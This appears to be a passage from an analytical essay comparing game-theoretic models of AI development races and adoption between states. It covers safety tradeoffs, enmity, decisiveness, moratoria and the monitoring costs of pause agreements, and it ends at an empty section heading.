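A hospital can download a model in an afternoon, but before doctors can use it for diagnosis, the hospital has to connect it to patient records, many of which may be on paper or in incompatible systems. The hospital also has to decide who checks the output, train the staff and change how they work. Most of these tasks take almost as long with a newer model.

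Anthropic found a similar obstacle in its September 2025 data on businesses. Models need the right background information for complex work, and some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise to supply it. AI use also tends to cover a narrower range of tasks where it is less common. Programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

Firms in the euro area can buy much the same models as American firms, but few rely on them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025. In that survey, 27% of firms did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. As in Eurostat's survey, firms most often named a lack of skills as the main barrier.

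Poorer countries face more of these barriers. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, lists weak digital infrastructure, low skills and limited finance. The World Bank warns that AI may stay in a few cities and elite institutions without reaching most of the economy, even where total investment is rising.

The delay in adoption therefore matters far more for incomes than the delay in models. Suppose AI adds 2% a year to the leader's output, and a follower gets the same gains later. If the follower is three months behind, AI puts the leader 0.5% ahead. If the follower's firms take ten years to reorganise, the lead is 22%. In either case, the lead stops growing once the follower's gains begin, and it widens again only if the delay lengthens or the leader's growth accelerates.

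### Where safety enters the models

None of the official analyses lowers its estimate of a country's growth to account for accidents, bans or lost trust. The World Bank discusses misaligned systems, cyberattacks and misuse as risks that governments must manage, but does not connect them to its argument about which countries fall behind. Clancy and Naugle include deliberate attacks on a rival's resources, but leave sabotage such as poisoned training data for later versions. Accidents are not among the causes in their diagram.

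Only the IMF's model gives a careful country any advantage, and it does so indirectly, through the quarter of the preparedness index that covers "regulation and ethics". Cerutti and colleagues justify including this part by arguing that good regulation maintains trust in AI, but it mostly measures the quality of a country's legal institutions. A country with good courts and digital laws would not score lower for weak AI testing.

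The effect is also small. China scores 0.15 on regulation and ethics, and the United States scores 0.22. If China matched the American score, its preparedness would rise from 0.64 to 0.71 and its productivity gain would grow by 11%. Assuming output rose in proportion, China's ten-year gain in the optimistic scenario would increase from 3.5% to about 3.9%.

The Council of Economic Advisers treats regulation as a cost and estimates that the Trump administration's economy-wide deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. The two analyses disagree about whether more regulation helps or hurts, but both assume the direction of the effect, and neither tests it for AI.

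### A careful and a hasty adopter

A small calculation can show what difference failures would make. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI adds *g* to a state's growth each year while the state is adopting it. Serious failures happen at a yearly rate of *p*, and each one stops further adoption for *d* years. The state keeps what it has already gained. On average it adopts for 1/*p* years, then stops for *d* years, so it spends a share 1/(1 + *pd*) of its time adopting. Its average gain over the long run is

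*g* / (1 + *pd*).

In this example, each serious failure stops adoption for four years. A careful state gains 1.6% a year while adopting and has a serious failure on average once in 50 years of use, so *p* = 0.02. A hasty state skips some testing and gains 2.0% a year, but fails more often.

| | Careful state's average gain | Hasty state's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Failures halt only the state responsible; hasty state's *p* = 0.05 | 1.48% | 1.67% |
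| Failures halt only the state responsible; hasty state's *p* = 0.20 | 1.48% | 1.11% |
| Every failure halts both states; hasty state's *p* = 0.05 | 1.25% | 1.56% |
| Every failure halts both states; hasty state's *p* = 0.20 | 0.85% | 1.06% |

When each state bears only its own failures, the two gain equally from AI on average if the hasty state's failure rate is *p* = 0.0875, or about one failure in 11 years of use. Below that rate, the hasty state gains more, even though it fails up to four times as often as the careful one. If these averages continued for 30 years, AI would raise the careful state's output by about 55%, and the hasty state's by 64% at the lower failure rate and 39% at the higher one.

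The length of the halt matters as much as the number of failures. If each failure stopped adoption for ten years, the hasty state would fall behind if it failed more than once every 20 years. If each halt lasted only about a month, as Italy's did when it blocked ChatGPT, the state would stay ahead unless it failed more than three times a year. By contrast, American utilities started almost no new reactors for three decades after Three Mile Island. Nobody knows how long a halt after an AI failure would last, and the length may differ between office software and systems that control weapons or power grids.

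Failures can also do direct damage. If each failure cost 2.4% of a year's output, as the 2022 cyberattack on Costa Rica did, the break-even rate would fall from 0.0875 to about 0.07.

If every failure halts adoption in both states, caution no longer helps a state get ahead. Both then spend the same share of their time adopting, and the hasty state gains more in the years when adoption continues, so it stays ahead however often it fails. At *p* = 0.20, the hasty state gets ahead even if only about half of each state's failures also halt the other.

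Both states still lose from the failures. At that rate, if the two states share every halt, the careful state's average gain drops from 1.48% to 0.85%. It could recover the difference only by making its rival safer or by persuading its own public that the rival's failures are little evidence about its own systems.

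## Models of how rivalry lowers safety

The calculation above assumed that one state was careful and the other hasty. In game-theoretic models, each side chooses how careful to be, knowing that its rivals are choosing too. Most of these models describe races to develop AI, and some of their results depend on features that the race to use AI lacks.

### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Full precautions therefore lower a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would.

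The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival wins without a disaster
- 0 for every team if the winner causes a disaster

The letter *e* stands for *enmity*, which is how much a team minds a rival's win. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

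Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader's safety follows in four steps.

1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
2. If the follower wins instead, it can expect a payoff equal to its own safety. It is therefore willing to lower its safety as far as *s*(1 − *e*) to win, but no further.
3. The leader has to stay level with a follower that goes that low. Its lead lets it keep *D* more safety than the follower, so *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *D*.
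4. This simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*. If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to about 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2, the same as it expects from losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing, so it would do better to overtake.

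As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team's best choice leaves both worse off than if both were completely safe. The leader would then still win and get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, so the leader cannot rely on it to stay safe.

Halving the lead has the same effect on safety as doubling enmity. In a tie, the formula gives a safety of zero, because any precaution would let the other team win.

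### The number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also allow for more than two teams and for teams that don't know how capable everyone is. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, teams tend to differ more in skill, so skipping precautions is less likely to change who wins. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
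|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these examples. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception, which occurs when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The benefit of adding teams can be small. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

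In two 2026 models of competing firms, more rivals also lead to more speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

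In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. The same cutoff determines whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the danger. A government that subsidises its AI companies could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms, but AGI would arrive sooner in both cases.

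*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, gives illustrative figures for the effect of additional rivals. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
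|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one pace for all three laboratories, chosen to maximize their total payoff. A racing laboratory goes faster because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and because it may win a commercial prize by arriving before the others. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces danger by at least 33 times as much as the common rule requires. The prize accounts for about nine-tenths of that required reduction. With a fourth laboratory, each would count only a quarter of the danger it creates and would have another rival to take the prize from.

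Gan's figures for three racing laboratories depend on assumptions and are not predictions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. He then calculated how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to produce that race. The 69 months depend on the same assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

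Gan's calculation of the effect of adding laboratories assumes that the total danger is fixed and each new laboratory takes over part of it. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in his examples, which include up to five laboratories. The second case is more relevant to states, because an accident in one country's programme doesn't become less likely when another country starts its own programme.

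### Luck and information

In the basic race, the team with the highest score wins for certain, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, its probability of winning is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

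where *k*₁ is its own performance and *k*₂ its rival's. They call *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is 0 the race is a coin toss, and when *m* is very large the better performer almost always wins. They expect low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for something that works, and high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one.

Luck protects safety even when two states are exactly tied. Suppose they are equally capable and both know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its probability of winning rises by *mx*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it wins half the time anyway, so the cut also costs it *x*/2 in extra risk. The gain and the loss are equal when *mes*/4 = 1/2, so

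*s* = 2/(*me*),

again with a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.2 | Safety of two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 0.1 |

A close race is therefore dangerous only if small leads matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are also usually more dangerous when the states are unequal.

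Models differ on whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A follower that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead, while a follower without this information can't be sure. But governments know at least something about their own programmes, so it is more practical to compare states that know only their own capability with states that also know their rivals'.

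Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when states know both their own and their rivals' capabilities, unless the race is very decisive. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. The first effect is larger when luck matters.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can add to the pressure to take risks. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

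Secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder for rivals to slow down together, because neither can be sure that the other has slowed down. Gan describes this effect in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Permanent racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough.

### Leaders and laggards

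In the basic race model, a larger lead always increases safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, finds that this does not always hold when states learn about a technology over time.

One model has two states and three levels of knowledge about a technology, and each state may move up a level in every period. At the first two levels, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. A state therefore has a reason to wait, but its rival may win in the meantime.

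A laggard's behavior depends on how hostile the states are and how likely its cruder technology is to work. If enmity is moderate, or the cruder technology has little chance of success, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the danger, because the laggard now has something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the cruder technology might well succeed, the laggard gambles on deploying a system it doesn't properly understand. In that case catching up lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A leader may also hurry to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

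Stafford and colleagues compare a competitor that gambles because it is behind to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A runner level with the leader has less need to cheat, and one very far behind gives up.

Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice for a third country to help the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, because reducing enmity between the two may lower the danger more. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, but a change in the gap between the states can make the race safer or more dangerous. An outsider might find it hard to tell which.

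### When a safety advance is partly spent on speed

A safety advance lets a state take less risk at the same speed or go faster at the same risk. This choice is part of the safety-performance tradeoff, which differs between models. In the basic race, a state gives up one unit of performance for every unit of safety. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can trade performance for safety by choosing a less powerful version.

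Stafford and colleagues find that a safety advance can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and two states are tied. Each state can deploy either the most powerful version or one that it fully understands how to limit, which carries a 5% risk of disaster per deployment. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk, both states choose the 5% version. If researchers lower the 21% risk to 16%, both states switch to the most powerful version, and each deployment becomes about three times as risky as before.

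The safety advance would have helped if the states had already been using the powerful version, because they would have had no riskier version to switch to. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the total danger between bitter rivals, who are already taking large risks. Between less hostile states, a small advance may increase the danger even when a large one would reduce it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it makes powerful weapons much safer, or first work on making less powerful versions more attractive.

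Gan finds a milder effect, in which laboratories use only part of a safety advance to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the three laboratories kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of computing power they put into capability from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. For the larger advances he tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

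Forcing laboratories to spend more on safety has a similar result. If every laboratory must raise the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the racing laboratories put the remaining 75% into capability and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls to 54%. In Gan's model, safety rules without a speed limit reduce the danger but do not slow the race. He applies this reasoning to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

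Developers can also use cheaper computing power for either performance or safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between the two. Spending more on safety improves the odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance can make a system harder to make safe. The parameter *θ* measures this difficulty. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety.

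Suppose quadrupling the computing power spent on either goal doubles what a developer gets from it. The developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and then doubles its spending on both goals.

| *θ* | Odds after doubling both | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper computing power improves safety if higher-performing systems are only slightly harder to control, and reduces it if they are much harder to control. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove the results in general.

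In one model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can pay for both performance and safety. If a government gives a small subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the rival may cut safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the extra danger. A state that wants a careful ally to win could cause the same problem by giving it modest help.

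### Applying the models to adoption

Most of these models assume one main prize, a race with a definite end, and a disaster that harms everyone. When states adopt AI, however, many can benefit at the same time, adoption is gradual, and much of the harm from careless use falls on the state responsible. Each of these differences weakens the pressure to cut safety, but none removes it in every case.

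#### Many winners

When several states can gain from AI, a rival's success harms each of them less, so enmity is lower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how much this can matter by adding to the basic race an agreement that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half and both teams value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 0.5 to an effective 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

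Adoption spreads the gains without such an agreement. A country that uses AI in its hospitals does not stop another country from doing the same. The basic model predicts full safety if enmity is no greater than the leader's advantage. But enmity stays high where states compete for the same thing, such as export customers or military superiority. A growing adoption gap could also raise enmity if governments saw a rival's economic growth as a threat.

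#### No finish line

Gradual adoption has low decisiveness, in the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because a late adopter loses only part of its gains. In their model, two equal states are fully safe if decisiveness multiplied by enmity is 2 or less, so having many winners and having no finish line reinforce each other.

An early lead may be worth a great deal if it lasts, for example because customers become tied to one supplier. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead in AGI into a lasting one. It warns that a government that misjudges this could overreact to a short-lived lead or ignore a lasting one. Believing that a lead will last is enough to make a government race, even if it is wrong.

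The absence of a finish line also creates a problem that the basic race model omits. In that model, the only drawback of precautions is that they worsen a team's position, so a team without rivals would be completely safe. A state that delays using AI, however, loses output even without rivals. It may therefore accept some risk for ordinary economic reasons, so low safety in a country that is adopting AI quickly does not prove that it is racing. Jensen and colleagues note that the result about large subsidies is also no longer strictly true if performance is valuable in itself, because a developer without serious competitors would still want some extra speed.

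#### Private risk

Changing one assumption in the basic race shows how much private risk helps. Suppose a disaster destroys only the winner's project, and the loser gets 1 − *e* whatever happens to the winner. The follower will then try to overtake only if it can win with a safety above 1 − *e*. The leader can keep *D* more safety than that, so

*s* = 1 − *e* + *D*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is:

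| Enmity | Disaster harms everyone | Disaster harms only the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Private risk makes the race much safer at moderate enmity, because a follower can avoid danger by letting the leader win. It makes no difference at an enmity of 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster. Losing would be somewhat better for a follower that could gain from the leader's accident, as some of Cruise's competitors did, and the leader could then be even safer.

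Stafford and colleagues likewise find that their main results hold when the harm falls mostly on the state that deploys the technology. A safety advance can still increase risk, and a capable laggard may still gamble. But leaders have one less reason to hurry, because a rival's disaster no longer threatens them.

Gan's figures separate the effect of the prize from the effect of shared danger. They give the following probabilities of catastrophe for three laboratories:

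| | Arriving early helps win a prize | Arriving early wins no prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory counts a third of the danger it adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 6% |

Removing the prize helps more here than making laboratories count all the danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, however, removing the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 10%, while making laboratories count all the danger lowers it to about 8%. Adoption often resembles the bottom right of the table, where there is no single prize and the user bears most of the harm. A state is closer to the top left when it competes for a large military advantage using a system that endangers everyone.

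#### More users, more accidents

The basic race model understates the risk of adoption in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas any state that uses a dangerous system might cause one. If each user has an independent 2% chance of causing a shared disaster, the total chance is 18% with ten users and 64% with fifty. Spreading the gains more widely can therefore reduce the pressure to race but increase the number of states that might cause a disaster.

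Rivalry may also weaken each state's reason to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. This result does not require the race to have a finish line, so it should also apply to shared risks from adoption, such as military systems that could start a war by mistake. It matters much less for a faulty medical system that harms only the country using it.

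#### What buyers demand

Competition can improve safety if customers reward safe products. Jensen and colleagues allow *θ* to be low or even negative, so that a system gets no harder to make safe as it performs better. Their example is self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are safe as well as capable. Developers in such a market keep safety high even when they are closely matched.

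This model formalises the case for safe adoption. It applies only if buyers can recognise a safe product and would bear much of the harm from an unsafe one. A hospital choosing diagnostic software may meet both conditions if it can rely on independent tests. The buyer of an AI system for cyberattacks may care very little whether the system could spread out of control abroad.

#### Where the race models still fit

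The results about safety advances carry over best to adoption, because they do not depend on a single prize or a shared disaster. A company that gets a more reliable AI agent may let it handle payments that the company used to check by hand. This can be sensible if the company bears all the risk, but if others bear part of it, the company will tend to use too much of the improvement to gain speed.

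The results about close races and about the number of rivals depend more on the prize. Countries that use AI to process tax returns are not racing each other, however many there are, but two armed forces preparing for a possible war may be, because each loses from the other's success and a short-lived advantage could decide the outcome. Private risk may not restrain armed forces. Stafford and colleagues point out that when the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aircraft accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil.

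## Models of when rival states can hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state cuts safety whatever it expects its rival to do. Rival states may instead be in a *coordination game*, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Two shops on the same street might both like to close on Sundays, for example, but each will open if it expects the other to. States in a coordination game need to reassure each other, but reassurance isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma because each state would gain by cheating even if it trusted its rival.

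### How beliefs change the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other adopts it later and gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of *c*.

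Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain in the chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this product is larger than *c*, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 and that a country which accelerates alone has a 75% chance of winning. Its expected payoffs under three sets of beliefs are:

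| Its choice and its rival's | Second place worth 4, harm of 1 | Second place worth 4, harm of 3 | Second place worth 7, harm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| It accelerates, rival holds back | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| It holds back, rival accelerates | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.75 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 4 | 7.5 |

When second place is worth 4 and the harm is 1, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. If it expects a harm of 3 instead, it prefers to hold back against a careful rival, because holding back is worth 7 and accelerating is worth 5.5. It also prefers to hold back against a careful rival if it believes second place is worth 7. In both cases it still accelerates if it expects its rival to, so these changes in belief make restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

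Both countries have to become worried enough to hold back. If one expects a harm of 3 and the other a harm of 1, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the countries share the same beliefs.

The value of second place depends on how much a country can gain from AI that it did not invent. If Ding is right that this gain is large, *B* is close to *A*, and even the race to develop AGI may be a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues cannot test this because they combine the payoffs from developing, spreading and adopting AGI. They also leave out, and defer to later work, the possibility that hasty development causes small accidents and a public backlash, which would reduce the advantage of going first.

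### What states earn in the meantime

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from their existing AI until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, neither gains by abandoning mutual restraint when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *u* − *v*,

where *u* is what a country earns per round when both are careful and *v* is what it earns by accelerating alone.

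With second place worth 4 and a harm of 1, the second bracket equals 0.5. Careful development then needs to earn only about 0.06 more per round than hasty development if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 0.5 more if the chance is 50%. If careful products earn more because people trust them, as proponents of safe adoption predict, ordinary profits could keep states careful even when the final prize tempts them to race, provided they think the prize is far off.

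Even if a country gains more in each round by racing, two rivals can still cooperate if each threatens to race permanently once the other does. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries gain more when both are careful than when both race. But a country can carry out the threat only if it notices that its rival has started racing.

### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

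*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could be in each of two states' own interest to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and between 0 and 1 if its rival wins safely. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A pause removes this risk but makes a state less likely to win.

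The RAND report and the paper by Roussel and colleagues differ on what a state can achieve by holding back alone. In RAND's model, the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country cannot make itself safer by holding back while its rival races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning safely. If it considers a catastrophe bad enough, it will pause even while its rival races.

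For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

| | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause, whatever they expect, if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Losing safely is worth 0, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing safely is worth 0, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

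Between the two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game. I use "luck" for what Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

 But one of the two states always wins in their equations, so the variable works like luck in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

A government that believed in a 15% risk of human extinction would probably put the cost well above 8.9, so the result depends heavily on whether governments believe in the risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also assume that a state must take a large risk to gain much speed. If the same speed came with a 5% risk, the lowest cost at which two equal states could sustain a pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

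A state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and losing safely is worth nothing. If the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing. It will race unless the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe is at least 3.9.

The word "moratorium" is also somewhat misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them later builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The results therefore apply to slower, careful development that is certain to succeed, and may not hold for a long ban that gives neither state the prize.

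Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before the US government began to prioritise speed. Governments may also value winning more than they did, which would offset the effect of that fear. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

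Governments may also underestimate the harm if they think only of accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds the risks of being overtaken and of war. Rivals cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, so both might enter a war expecting to win. A state might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Fear of war gives states a reason to hold back, but fear of being overtaken can push them to race by making second place look worse.

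### How long a pause could last

Even when a pause benefits both states, each may gain by breaking it secretly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his model of racing laboratories to a pause between two states.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Suppose it is 30 units behind and at first gains 1 unit a month from research and 4 from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed, because it has less left to learn as the gap narrows. In Gan's model, the follower also starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

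In his scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for a year and 7% if both pause for two. These figures assume that the first country to finish the race ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the probability after a two-year pause is 79%.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

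As the pause goes on, there is less time to discover a secret programme before it catches up. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later has more of it and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap has not changed. To keep the chance of discovery at 32%, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time to discover a secret advance by the follower | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
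|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

In the model, cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the payoff from cooperating falls to 1.0, the same as each country would get from racing. It can last until month 25.5 if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, because a safer pause is worth more to both. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

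These dates follow from assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss, although in his scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish the race first.

The results change considerably with other values. If governments believed that a race carried the scenario's 80% risk, the leader would at first rather let the follower get ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier in the RAND report and the moratorium paper, but in Gan's model it can also make restraint harder by weakening the threat that deters cheating.

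Deterrence also leaves a large chance that cheating would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, there is a 68% chance that a secret advance would not be discovered in time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovering it in time would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

### Inspection and secrecy

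Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it may reveal. He cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may learn how its owner trains permitted ones. In Gan's example, an agreement could not start if monitoring used about three-quarters more resources, so even a moderate loss of secrets could prevent one. The follower's inspectors might also learn methods that help it catch up faster, which would leave less time to discover cheating.

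In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider an agreement in which the leader shares some knowledge and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research in return. It follows the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they did not seek weapons. Offering the laggard money works less well, because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer has a reason to pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement.

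Stafford and Trager find that such agreements can work without perfect monitoring, but when the rewards for winning are high, the gap between the rivals must be neither too small nor too large. Gan's results also show a difficulty with close rivals. If the follower in his model had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at his baseline monitoring cost.

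### Promising not to use a lead

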